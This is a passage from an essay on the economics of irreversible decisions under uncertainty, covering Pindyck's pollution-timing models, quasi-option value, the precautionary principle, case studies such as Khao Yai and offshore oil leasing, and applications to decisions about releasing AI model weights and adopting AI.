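Pindyck's example also assumes that a late rule still works. In the $30 case, a rule adopted in year ten prevents about 69 percent of the damage that would follow if the government never acted. The rest comes from tons emitted during the delay. But ten more years of pollution might push an ecosystem into a worse state that it would not recover from even if emissions stopped. If this reduced the benefit of a late rule from $3.75 billion to less than about $3.49 billion, a loss of only 7 percent, acting now would be better. If the benefit fell below $2 billion, the late rule would not be worth adopting, and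 waiting would have no value. A risk of sudden harm during the ten years would further weaken the case for waiting.

### When repeal recovers part of the cost

The $2 billion need not all be lost if the rule proves unnecessary, because part of it may be yearly payments that would stop on repeal. Pindyck therefore lets the government repeal the rule in year ten and recover a fraction of the cost.

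If the government repeals the rule, emissions start again. In the $10 case they would do $1.25 billion of damage, so repeal makes sense only if it recovers more than that amount, which is 62.5 percent of the original cost. If it would recover less, the government would keep the rule and the earlier results would still hold.

If repeal recovers 90 percent, the government gets back $1.8 billion and accepts $1.25 billion of damage, a gain of $0.55 billion. The chance of making that gain in ten years is worth $184 million today. Adding it raises the value of acting now from $500 million to $684 million, while waiting is still worth $587 million. Acting now is better whenever repeal recovers more than about 75 percent. Between 62.5 and 75 percent, the government would repeal the rule if it proved unnecessary, but should still wait before adopting it.

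The option to repeal also changes the effect of uncertainty. At 90 percent recovery, widening the possible damage to zero or $40 does not change the $98 million advantage of acting now. The government can respond to the news whether or not it has adopted the rule, so a wider range adds as much to the value of acting as to the value of waiting. The choice then depends on whether ten years of pollution would do more damage than the government would save by paying later and avoiding the unrecoverable part of the cost.

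The best time to adopt two rules can therefore differ even if their total costs are the same. A yearly fee for testing AI models would end as soon as the rule was repealed, but a company that had scrapped specialised equipment to comply would have to buy it again. Pindyck adds that firms that thought a rule might be repealed would delay some of their compliance spending, which makes more of the total recoverable. They would presumably also cut less pollution in the meantime, which his example leaves out.

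A rule can also require only a partial cut. Pindyck considers a case in which each further cut costs more than the last, so the government must choose how much to cut as well as when. Ending all emissions in this case would cost $3 billion. If the government acts at once, its best plan is to cut about 108,000 of the 300,000 tons. Waiting is still better by $68 million, because the government can then cut 212,500 tons if the damage turns out to be high and only about 4,000 if it turns out to be low.

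This also depends on the cost of the first steps. In the original version, permanently eliminating the first ton of yearly emissions costs $4,000. If it costs $1,000 instead, and the cost of further cuts rises at the same rate as before, acting now is worth $76 million more than waiting. So cheap initial measures can be worth taking immediately even when the full programme is not.

### Choosing the moment to act

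The ten-year delay is artificial, since a government can usually adopt a rule whenever it likes. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) lets the damage per ton move randomly from its current level, as the value of a project does in McDonald and Siegel's model. The government always knows the current damage per ton but remains uncertain about its future level. Its best plan is to adopt the rule when the damage per ton first reaches a threshold.

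With the same costs, emissions and decay rate as before, the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test at any damage above $16 a ton. If the damage has no trend and its yearly volatility is 20 percent, the correct threshold is $32. The multiplier is again γ/(γ − 1), which equals 2 here. At the current damage of $20 a ton, adopting the rule today is worth $0.5 billion, while the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion.

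More volatility raises the threshold further, to about $60 at 40 percent and $101 at 60 percent. Slower decay lowers it, to about $27 with a 1 percent decay rate and 20 percent volatility. A government that expected the damage to grow would also act at a lower threshold.

The reason to wait remains even when the government can cut emissions gradually. Each additional cut has its own sunk cost, and Pindyck finds that the government should make it only when the damage reaches the same multiple of the usual threshold. In a simulation where the damage is expected to grow by 1 percent a year, a government facing no uncertainty would immediately cut emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000. Under uncertainty, it would make a smaller first cut and reduce emissions more slowly afterwards.

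Some of Pindyck's other continuous-time results contain a mathematical error. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, report that both his papers were published with incorrect solutions, and show how to find the correct ones numerically. The error does not affect the $32 threshold, which assumes that damage rises in proportion to the stock of pollution. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* proves the solution for that case and finds the error in the case where damage rises with the square of the stock. The ten-year example is also unaffected, because it does not use the faulty method.

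In *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Saphores (2002) assumes that the damage function is known and that the uncertainty comes from random fluctuations in the stock of pollution. In his model, damage rises with the square of the stock, so an unexpected increase does more harm than an equal decrease prevents.

When the size of the fluctuations does not depend on the stock, uncertainty delays action, as Pindyck found. But he overestimated the delay, because his equations allowed the stock to fall below zero. In one numerical example, the government should act when the stock reaches 10.67 million tons if there is no uncertainty. With uncertainty, that threshold rises to 25.75 million tons under Pindyck's equations, but only to 18.5 million if the stock cannot fall below zero.

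If the fluctuations grow with the stock, the result can reverse. More uncertainty then sharply raises average future damage but doesn't change the cost of the rule. Above a certain level of uncertainty, the government should cut emissions immediately, however small the stock. Below that level, Saphores finds that either the sunk cost or the sunk benefit can outweigh the other. As with the good news principle, the argument for waiting is much weaker when greater uncertainty also raises expected harm.

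In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023) assume that the government doesn't know whether the cost of each unit of pollution is trending up or down, because random fluctuations hide the trend. It updates the probability that costs are rising as it observes them, and should act once that probability passes a threshold. Larger fluctuations delay action on average, while steeper possible trends bring it forward. The threshold also rises over time, so a probability that would justify the rule in the first year may not be enough in the tenth.

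In all these models, the government chooses when to adopt a costly rule, and emissions otherwise continue unchanged. In Pommeret and Prieur's model, the government also chooses its emissions at every moment, and the rule is a single expensive clean-up that reduces the stock of pollution to the level the government wants. Without the clean-up, the stock can fall only through natural decay.

In their model, greater uncertainty raises the level of damage at which the clean-up should begin, so it happens later. Greater uncertainty also lowers the amount of pollution the government should allow to build up before then. With their estimates for carbon dioxide, including a clean-up cost of about $27 a ton, the best stock of pollution is smaller than it would be in an analysis that ignored both irreversibilities. It would be larger only if the clean-up cost less than about $10 a ton, because being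 able to clean up cheaply later makes pollution today less serious. Uncertainty can therefore justify postponing an expensive programme while limiting the activity that might make it necessary.

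## Whether the prospect of better evidence calls for more caution

Pindyck's models and most of their successors show how uncertainty affects the best time to act. In 1974 Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied a narrower question, whether a society that will get better evidence before its next decision should be more careful today than one that faces the same odds but will not get that evidence. They showed that it should be at least as careful if the choice is all or nothing, like the dam, or if benefits are linear, so that the last acre developed is worth as much as the first.

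Most policy choices are matters of degree. A government decides how much carbon dioxide to allow, for example, and each further ton is usually worth a little less to the economy and does a little more harm. In such cases, the prospect of better evidence can call for more caution or for less. Whether uncertainty itself justifies caution is a separate question. Uncertainty about the damage may be a reason to cut emissions, but a society that expects to know more soon may need to cut them by less than one that doesn't.

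### Highways and farms

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that the 1974 result can hold when the choice is a matter of degree. In his example, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways. She can pave more in the second period, but she can't turn highway back into farmland. Before her second choice, she learns something about what farms and highways will be worth. Epstein proves that the more informative she expects this news to be, the more farmland she should leave unpaved in the first period, even though benefits are not linear.

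The reasoning applies to each acre separately. If the news favours highways, she will pave a spared acre anyway, so having spared it gains her nothing extra, but if the news favours farms, she will be glad to have it. The prospect of news affects her first choice only if some possible reports would lead her to pave more and others would make her wish she had paved less. If two reports would both lead her to pave more, being able to tell them apart later doesn't change her first choice.

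This works because paving today affects later benefits only by limiting what she can choose. But a ton of carbon dioxide emitted today adds to later damage no matter what anyone chooses afterwards.

The result also depends on a strict limit on undoing the decision. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, rework Arrow and Fisher's problem as a decision about how much of a forest to cut. Instead of assuming that nobody can replant, they assume costs that rise smoothly. The prospect of learning can then make the first cut larger or smaller, depending on the third derivatives of the cost function, which few analysts could estimate.

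### Epstein's condition

Let x₁ be the amount of a risky activity today, such as emissions, and x₂ the amount chosen later. The list p gives the probability pᵢ of each possible state of the world θᵢ, as the decision-maker will judge it once the news is in. With those beliefs, the best she can do is

J(x₁, p) = max over x₂ of Σ pᵢ U(x₁, x₂, θᵢ)

where U is her total payoff. The marginal value of today's choice, ∂J/∂x₁, is what she gains from one more unit of x₁, given that she will later choose x₂ as well as she can. Epstein shows that the effect of learning depends on how this marginal value varies with beliefs:

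- If ∂J/∂x₁ is concave in p, better information lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂J/∂x₁ is convex in p, better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.

Information is better here if everyone who might use it would be at least as well off with it. Better information spreads later beliefs further apart but leaves their average at today's belief. If the probability is 50 percent today, for example, useless news leaves it there, while perfect news moves it to 0 or 100 percent. If the marginal value of emissions is a concave function of these beliefs, spreading them out lowers its average, so the society should emit less. If it is convex, the average rises and the society should emit more. If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular odds and news.

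The signs reverse if x₁ measures restraint instead of risky activity. In Epstein's highway problem, x₁ is the farmland left intact and the marginal value is convex, so better information makes it optimal to leave more of it.

### How learning can raise emissions

Suppose a society can emit in two periods, and emitting *a* units in a period brings a benefit of 12*a* − *a*²/2. It would then emit 12 units in each period if emissions were harmless. Total emissions of *S* over both periods do damage of *xS*²/2, where *x* is equally likely to be 0 or 2.

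If society will never learn x, it acts on the average value of x, which is 1, and emits 4 units in each period. If it will instead learn x before the second period, it should emit 6 units today, then 12 more if the gas proves harmless and none if it proves harmful.

The second society emits more because it will cut emissions sharply later if the gas is harmful. That keeps the stock low, which reduces the harm from each unit already emitted. Starting from 4 units, the expected damage from one more unit is 8 without learning and about 5.3 with it.

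The value of learning x also shows this. It is worth 12 to a society that has emitted nothing and 27 to one that has emitted 6 units, which has more to lose by misjudging what to do next. The dam example showed the opposite pattern, with information worth 25 to a planner who had kept the valley and nothing to one who had flooded it. Salanié and Treich make the general point that learning favours first choices that make later mistakes more harmful, because someone who knows more will make fewer mistakes.

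Irreversibility still matters. Let x be 4 with a probability of one in four and otherwise 0, so its average is still 1. The society that won't learn still emits 4. If the society that will learn could later remove gas from the air, it should emit 8 today and plan to remove 4 if the news is bad. If nobody can remove the gas, it should emit 6. Being unable to remove gas makes the society that will learn more cautious, but the prospect of learning still makes it less cautious than the society that won't.

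Uncertainty alone has had no effect so far, because damage is proportional to x and the society cares only about averages. Now suppose that the gas is equally likely to cause no warming or twice the expected amount, and that damage rises with the square of the warming. A planner who used the average amount of warming would emit 4 units. But twice the warming does four times the damage, so average damage is double what she assumed. Without learning, she should therefore emit only 2.4 units, a cut of 1.6. If she will learn the truth before the second period and cannot remove the gas, she should emit 4 units, so the prospect of learning cancels the cut.

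### What the climate models found

Economists who advised on climate policy in the 1990s often cited the 1974 papers to argue that expecting to learn more was a reason to cut emissions sooner. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions.

The society with 12 units to emit faces a problem of the same form. As long as it can still adjust its later emissions, the marginal value of emitting today is convex in its beliefs about x. Once it expects damage so high that it would stop emitting, it cannot cut later emissions any further, and the marginal value bends the other way. Epstein's theorem therefore cannot settle the question of caution for every kind of news.

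Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition under which learning calls for lower emissions. In a working-paper version, they also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to David Maddison's 1994 empirical warming model. They found that, for most parameter values, a society that expects better information about damage should abate less now than one that does not.

The shape of the benefit and damage curves partly explains this. With quadratic curves, as in the example, learning raises first-period emissions as long as the society can adjust later. Salanié and Treich show that some logarithmic functions remove this effect and some square-root functions reverse it, so choosing quadratic functions for convenience may also determine the result.

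Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, compared the risk of irreversible emissions with the risk of buying abatement equipment that proves unnecessary, a sunk cost of the kind Pindyck described. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), he simulated a growing economy in which people learn about climate damage over time. The accumulation of gas did not significantly change the best policy, but sunk abatement capital reduced investment in abatement. His results also suggested that a temporary carbon tax might do better than a permanent one because it would leave more flexibility.

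Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, objected to how Kolstad defined his terms. He treated capital as sunk if it wore out slowly, but durable equipment need not be sunk if its owner can put it to another use. He treated the buildup of greenhouse gas as irreversible if emissions could not be negative, but a stock that decays can shrink without negative emissions. He also assumed that emissions do not affect the chance of a catastrophe.

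In their own simulations, a society divides a fixed income each period between consumption, which causes emissions, and abatement capital. If a catastrophe comes, the society learns whether the damage is high or low and can adjust. Consumption rose by less than 1 percent when capital was harder to turn back into consumption, and fell by much more when the emitted gas was more persistent. When the chance of catastrophe rose with the stock of gas, the difficulty of converting capital made no difference and the effect of the gas's persistence grew.

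That ranking is fragile. Their "irreversible" gas decayed by 30 percent a period instead of 50 percent, and their "irreversible" capital was half convertible instead of fully convertible. These two changes have no obvious common scale. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, again found that the pollutant had the stronger effect, but nobody in their model acts on new information, so learning cannot explain the extra caution. Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, used a two-period model with learning and found that sunk capital had the stronger effect.

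None of this contradicts Ulph and Ulph, who asked what happens when a society expects to learn more. Narain and Fisher's simulations with learning hold the learning fixed and vary the degree of reversibility. In the example with a one-in-four chance of harm, Narain and Fisher's comparison is between 8 units and 6, while Ulph and Ulph's is between 4 and 6.

### Prudence and the precautionary principle

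The precautionary principle, which appears in several treaties and national laws, is the best-known official rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when economics would support the principle. They took it to mean that a society expecting scientific progress should make at least as much effort to prevent harm today as one that faces the same risk but expects no progress.

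In their model people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, as asbestos did, and part of what they consume today stays in the environment. Later damage reduces later consumption, which people value according to a utility function v. Two features of v matter. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. If the risk is small, or has only two possible outcomes, better information reduces consumption today if and only if

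P ≥ 2A

The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on caution today. Better information will let people manage the risk more efficiently, so they can expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back now. But their later exposure to the risk will also depend on what they learn, and prudent people prepare for a more variable future by consuming less today. The second effect outweighs the first when the condition is met.

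For the common power function, v = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. At γ = 1, the logarithmic case, a doubling of consumption is worth the same to rich and poor, and learning has no effect. According to Gollier and colleagues, estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle whether γ is above or below 1 in real societies. They also point out that many climate models use logarithmic utility, which may be why learning hardly matters in those models.

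In their simulations, the effect of better news on today's consumption depends heavily on γ. Two levels of toxicity are equally likely at first, and the best news shifts the odds to 70:30. At γ = ½, the prospect of that news cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if nobody can reduce the toxic stock faster than it decays. At γ = 2, better news raises consumption without that limit. With the limit, consumption first rises as the news improves, then dips slightly, then rises again.

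Gollier and colleagues' test is more demanding than the Rio wording, which forbids using a lack of certainty as an excuse for inaction. A society can meet the Rio standard and still do less because it expects to learn more. The society that emits 6 units when it could emit 12, for example, is already cutting its emissions by half. Pindyck's pollution rule is harder to reconcile with the principle, because it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test and the government should still wait ten years before adopting it.

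In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich add a third possible justification for caution, a dislike of risks whose odds are unknown. This justification rests on uncertainty and doesn't depend on expecting better evidence. They also warn that interest groups can exploit gaps in the evidence and governments can use the principle for protectionism. Elsewhere they conclude that the rule of keeping more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh it.

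### Sufficient but not necessary

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that economists have dismissed the irreversibility effect too quickly. If the marginal value of emitting is concave, the prospect of learning calls for more caution, whatever the probabilities and whatever information arrives. Such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the prospect of learning may still call for more caution in a particular case that doesn't meet them.

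The reply is right for a particular decision, but Gollier and colleagues used "necessary" in a different sense, because they wanted a result that holds for every improvement in information. The reply also doesn't apply under power utility with γ above 1 and no constraint on later choices. The marginal value is then convex, so by Epstein's own theorem better information can never make the society more cautious. The question stays open when a constraint might bind, as in the simulation with γ = 2.

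Narain and colleagues also dispute what counts as flexible. In another of Epstein's problems, a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers once it knows. The prospect of better information about the price may lead the firm to buy more machines or fewer, a result Epstein considered ambiguous. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm could still produce. A small stock of machines leaves a wider range if workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does if they can't. In both cases, the prospect of better information moves the firm towards the wider range.

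This preserves the effect by no longer equating flexibility with doing less, so a policymaker has to work out which choice is the flexible one before she can apply it. Salanié and Treich doubt that the word "flexibility" helps, because if the prospect of learning is a reason to make choices that leave later mistakes more damaging, most people may see those choices as less flexible.

Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails in Epstein's savings problem. A person spreads her wealth over three periods and will get news about the return on her later savings. Saving more now would keep more options open, yet if γ is above 1, the prospect of more informative news leads her to save less. They ran simulations with preferences that separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time, and traced the failure to dislike of uneven consumption. They call the case special because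 analysts usually just add up an investment's discounted benefits. It is less special for a whole society's consumption, since under the standard power function any γ above 1 implies the same dislike of unevenness.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, another version of their argument, offers a more usable test, under which the effect holds if information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. The decision whether to publish an AI model's weights clearly meets this condition, because evidence that the model is dangerous is worth far more to a company that has held the weights back than to one that cannot recall the copies. Expecting such evidence therefore strengthens the case for holding back.

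The effect of expecting better evidence is less clear for a ministry deciding how much of its work to hand to an AI system. If the ministry could quickly return the work to people, evidence about the system's faults might be most valuable when it relied on the system heavily, so expecting that evidence soon would be a reason to restrain use less. If the staff who could take over would be gone by then, the ministry could do little with the evidence, and expecting it would again favour restraint.

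## How large the value is in real decisions, and who uses it

Theory sometimes shows whether expecting better evidence calls for more caution, but the size of the effect depends on the case. Economists have estimated quasi-option value (QOV) for few real places, and in most of those estimates it matters less than ordinary questions about what the place is worth.

### A forest in Thailand

*Valuation and Management of Tropical Forests* (Albers, Fisher and Hanemann, 1995) studies Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. It divides about 2,130 square kilometres into four plots and compares three uses for each. Preservation brings income from tourism and forest products, and protects the soil and water that nearby farms depend on. Under the intermediate use, villagers clear small fields, farm them for two years and let the forest grow back. Development means permanent farms and, where the land allows,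 eucalyptus plantations. Preserved land can be switched to any use later, and land in intermediate use can still be developed, but development is irreversible.

The manager chooses a land use for each of three periods. Each period lasts twelve years, the length of a eucalyptus investment cycle, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Only the future benefits of preservation are uncertain. In the high state, the park keeps a viable population of elephants and the benefits grow by 2.5 percent a year. In the low state, tourism revenue falls sharply. Albers and colleagues assumed the high state had a probability of 50 percent in the second period and 25 percent in the third, and described these odds as a plausible scenario.

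They then compared two managers. The "traditional" one plans using average values and expects no new information, while the "foresighted" one knows she will learn each period's benefits at its start. Both can postpone development, so the difference between the values they put on undeveloped land is QOV.

Both managers develop the degraded outer edge, preserve the band of forest inside it, and choose the intermediate use for a small plot outside the park. They disagree about the park's core, 1,043 square kilometres of forest, which the traditional manager develops and the foresighted manager preserves. Expecting to learn therefore roughly doubles the preserved area, although QOV is only 1.6 percent of what the foresighted manager thinks the land is worth. A value this small can change the decision if the core is worth nearly as much preserved as developed.

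| Assumptions | QOV as a share of total value | Result for the core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original case | 1.6% | Only the foresighted manager preserves it |
| No discounting | 1.8% | Both preserve it |
| 20 percent discount rate | 0% | Neither preserves it |
| Eucalyptus fails after two periods | 1.6% | Both preserve it |
| News in the second period also helps predict the third | 1.7% | Only the foresighted manager preserves it |

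Quasi-option value (QOV) is highest without discounting, but it doesn't change the decision in that case because both managers would preserve the core anyway. Misjudging how long eucalyptus will grow on poor soil could matter as much as ignoring QOV, since changing that assumption alone also changes the traditional manager's plan for the core.

The headline result, however, conflicts with the working paper's own table of benefits, in which developing the core at once is worth about 12 percent more than preserving it, even if the high state occurs in both later periods. On those figures neither manager would preserve the core, so either the table or the reported plan must be wrong. The study is better evidence of how a small QOV could change a decision than of what was best for Khao Yai.

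Albers (2001), in *A Spatial-Intertemporal Model for Tropical Forest Management*, studied the park again with five-year periods and a more detailed model. In this model, land can recover after light farming, and neighbouring plots affect each other. For example, a large unbroken forest attracts more visitors and shelters more wildlife than separate pieces do, and resorts profit from being next to it.

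In this version, QOV was 0.03 percent of the park's value and did not change the best plan. Managing the whole park as a single block, as the Thai forestry department did, lowered the park's value by 5.8 percent, nearly 200 times the QOV. When Albers extended the model from 15 years to 30 and widened the gap between the high and low states, QOV did change the plan, but only for a manager who ignored how plots affect each other. That manager would develop the core if she expected no new information, and leave it undeveloped if she expected some.

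Albers and colleagues had already explained that quasi-option value was small in Khao Yai because discounting reduces the weight of later periods and the possible outcomes are fairly close together. They expected larger values for tropical forests worldwide, because scientists disagree widely about what those forests contribute to the climate and what their species may be worth.

### Estimates by other methods

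van Kooten and Schipper (2002), in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica when Nonuse Benefits are Uncertain but Rising*, written with Erwin Bulte, asked how much primary forest Costa Rica should keep in its humid lowlands. Instead of a few periods with high and low states, they modelled a forest whose value to people who never visit it is uncertain but tends to rise.

The uncertainty substantially strengthened the case for conservation, but the upward trend mattered more, as did whether other countries would pay Costa Rica for the benefits they receive from its forests. Without such payments, some further clearing might be justified. Krutilla and Cicchetti had found something similar in Hells Canyon, where the trends in the benefits of development and preservation were enough to decide the case without calculating QOV.

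A survey in Iowa produced a much larger figure. Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008) asked people what they would pay for cleaner water in Clear Lake. According to the OECD chapter on quasi-option value, they measured how much less people would pay for an immediate improvement if they could instead wait a year and learn more about it. This difference, called the commitment cost, was more than 75 percent of the average amount people were willing to pay.

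The irreversible step here is paying for the clean-up, so the value of waiting counts against environmental protection, as in Pindyck's pollution example. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.6 percent from Thailand, because it is a share of what people would pay for one improvement, not of the lake's total value. It also comes from only 158 people answering hypothetical questions.

In a survey about restoring a coastal wetland in Sardinia, by contrast, the prospect of learning more made residents more cautious. Those who were told that researchers might discover more about the wetland's scientific and cultural value were willing to pay more for plans that avoided irreversible changes in the meantime.

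Fisher and Hanemann propose questioning the planner instead of the public, but they show that the most she would pay for information may differ from the least she would accept to go without it. The two amounts are sure to match only if extra income is a perfect substitute for the information.

### What the OECD advises

The OECD chapter advises analysts not to list QOV among a forest's benefits beside timber, tourism and clean water. QOV is a gain from deciding better, and it appears only when an analyst compares a plan that uses later information with one that does not. An analyst who has worked out the full value of waiting has therefore already included QOV, and adding it would count the same learning twice. The rule that compares NPV with QOV and SOV does add it, but only to correct a now-or-never comparison.

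According to the chapter, the size of QOV also matters less than whether allowing for delay changes the decision. This fits the Thai results, where the largest QOV did not change the decision. The practical advice is to draw the decision tree with waiting as one branch and ask what information could arrive before the next choice. The chapter does not set a standard percentage to add for irreversibility, and the estimates so far would not support one.

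### The offshore oil case

In the United States, an environmental group went to court to make the Department of the Interior calculate the value of waiting. Federal law requires the department to publish a five-year schedule of offshore areas where oil companies may bid for drilling leases. The department must weigh the oil and gas that might be found against possible damage to the sea and coast, and it supports its choices with detailed cost-benefit analysis.

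In *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (2013), the legal scholar Michael Livermore argued that this analysis treated leasing as a now-or-never choice and so led the department to lease too early. Oil prices, drilling costs and spill damage are all uncertain, and the department could learn more about each by waiting. Livermore pointed out that private firms already extensively used models that price the option to wait.

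Livermore distinguished the value of waiting for information from another reason to wait. If the net revenue from a barrel is rising faster than other investments would grow, leaving the oil in the ground pays even if nobody learns anything. That gain is part of SOV. He focused on information partly because the department expected oil prices to rise by only 2 percent a year.

He also argued the case in court for the Center for Sustainable Economy, an Oregon non-profit. The group challenged the 2012–2017 schedule, which listed 12 possible sales in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. The law required the department to consider timing, and earlier rulings required it to quantify costs where it could. The group therefore claimed that it was irrational not to quantify the value of delay.

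In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted that delaying a decision to drill has a "tangible present economic benefit", because technology improves and the harm from fossil fuels becomes better understood. But the court rejected the Center's claim. It found that no method for pricing this benefit in offshore leasing was well enough established to make it irrational for the Interior Department not to use it. The Center had conceded that the petroleum industry had no settled practice of pricing information about environmental damage.

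The department had considered the value of delay qualitatively. It examined the alternative of postponing sales until it had evaluated spill response, drilling safety reforms and the existing condition of the environment. It also scheduled the sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, off northern Alaska, late in the five-year period, partly to gather more information first. The court held that this qualitative analysis was enough.

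The D.C. Circuit called its holding narrow. It said an agency may not replace a well-established calculation with a verbal assessment whenever that is convenient, and suggested that ignoring the value of delay might be irrational once the method for calculating it was in common use. The ruling left the department free to try the method, but it gives agencies little reason to adopt it first, even though a method can't become common until someone does.

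### What an estimate needs

To estimate the value of a delay, an analyst has to state in advance what the decision-maker could learn, when, and how likely each finding is. For offshore oil, the judges noted, this would mean forecasting progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy. The department would also have had to value benefits and harms that nobody had yet identified, and estimate the chance that new developments would make those harms milder.

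Khao Yai was easier, because researchers had studied its wildlife, tourism, soils and farming for years, and a survey had estimated how much people valued keeping elephants in Thailand. But the studies valued the park as a whole, so Albers had to assume how the total was divided among the plots. No one had estimated the probability that the elephants would survive, so she assumed 50 percent.

That guess turned out to matter little. In her model, a manager who expects news preserves the small plot outside the park if the high state has at least a 3 percent chance, and one who expects no news does so above 6 percent. QOV therefore changes the decision only between those two figures, and at any higher probability both managers preserve the plot. An analyst who can't estimate a probability can instead calculate the threshold at which the decision would change and judge whether the true probability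 is likely to be above it.

A company deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights has some of the inputs needed to estimate quasi-option value. Only publishing is irreversible, so the company can wait and publish later but cannot publish and then withdraw the weights. It can estimate the revenue it would lose by waiting, though users' losses are harder to estimate. If it has scheduled further safety tests, it also knows roughly what they will measure and when the results will arrive.

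It is much harder to estimate how often a model that passes those tests will still be dangerous in use. In the dam example, the survey was worth waiting for only if it was right more than 70 percent of the time, and tests for most of the AI harms that worry people have no comparable accuracy figure. There is also no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is or how much damage it would do.

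An invented example shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose a company will publish a model's weights unless it learns that the model is dangerous. Further tests would delay publication at a cost of $10 million and catch half of all dangerous models, with no false alarms. If publishing a dangerous model would do $2 billion of net harm, the delay is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 percent. If the harm would be $200 billion, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent. Two people whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of 100 would therefore set thresholds that differ by the same factor.

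The inputs are easier to find for more ordinary decisions. A hospital deciding whether to replace some of its staff with AI can measure the system's errors in a trial and estimate how long it would take to hire and train new staff if it had to reverse the change. It can also decide before the trial what error rate would lead it to keep the staff.

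## Learning by waiting and learning by using the technology

In the dam example, information arrived over time whether or not anyone built the dam, which is learning by waiting. A hospital that tries out an AI system learns about it by using it. This is learning by doing, where information arrives only as people develop or deploy the technology further. In that case, holding back may keep an option open without ever producing the information that would make the option useful.

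### When only development teaches

In 1984 the economist A. M. Freeman and, independently, J. R. Miller and F. Lad pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's result depends on learning by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, agree. The case for some development is stronger if people can learn the consequences of an irreversible development only by undertaking it.

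In the valley example, suppose the decision-maker is 80 percent sure that the valley is valuable, so preserving all of it is worth 80 and developing all of it is worth 60. She now has a third option, which is to develop a tenth of it. If she learns nothing from doing so, the expected total falls from 80 to 78. But if the small development reveals what the valley is worth, she can make the right choice for the other nine-tenths, and the total rises to 87. She should therefore develop a tenth of the valley, even if she would otherwise have preserved all of it. The longer formula for quasi-option value (QOV) subtracts the value of news to someone who has taken the step, so QOV here is −9.

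The answer also depends on how much of the valley she must develop to learn. In this example, developing land to learn is worthwhile if it takes less than a third of the valley. If the chance of learning equals the share of the valley she develops, she should develop none of it, because she would destroy too much to find out.

Fisher and Hanemann doubt that learning by doing is common in disputes over nature. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but nobody has to clear a forest to study its medicinal plants. They argue that development tends to reveal its own economic benefits, while separate research can reveal the environmental costs. In the abstract of the published version (1987), they call the finding that QOV is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning, though it fails in the valley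 example. Their argument is also weaker for AI, because some of its harms may be discoverable only through use.

Cutting back on an activity can also help people learn about its effects. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2015) consider someone who is unsure whether greenhouse gases or natural causes are warming the planet. As long as emissions follow their trend, both explanations fit the data. A sharp change in emissions, up or down, would show which is right after about 15 years. A cut and an equal increase would be equally informative, but nobody could take back the extra gas if it turned out to be the cause, so even someone who is unsure should cut emissions. This happened with acid rain in Norway, where sulphur emissions fell sharply while people still disputed the cause. The lakes then became less acidic, which convinced most of the doubters. This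 kind of experiment only works for an activity that is already widespread, not for a system that nobody uses yet. For example, a school system that already uses chatbots widely could learn from withdrawing them in some schools.

### When time alone brings the evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents one of the first economic models of how fast to adopt a technology like generative AI while still learning about its risks. The figures here come from the working paper rather than the 2024 journal version.

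Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which they call a disaster. They assume that the damage in each sector using it is proportional to how productive the technology has become, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. After a disaster, some sectors can return to the old technology, but others cannot. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

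Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has a constant hazard, which is the chance per year that it occurs given that it has not occurred yet. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the probability that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, that probability starts at 20 percent, and the hazard if a disaster is coming is 5 percent a year. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

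A sector should switch once a year's gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being caught using it. With the values in their example, this means

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(r − g_N)]

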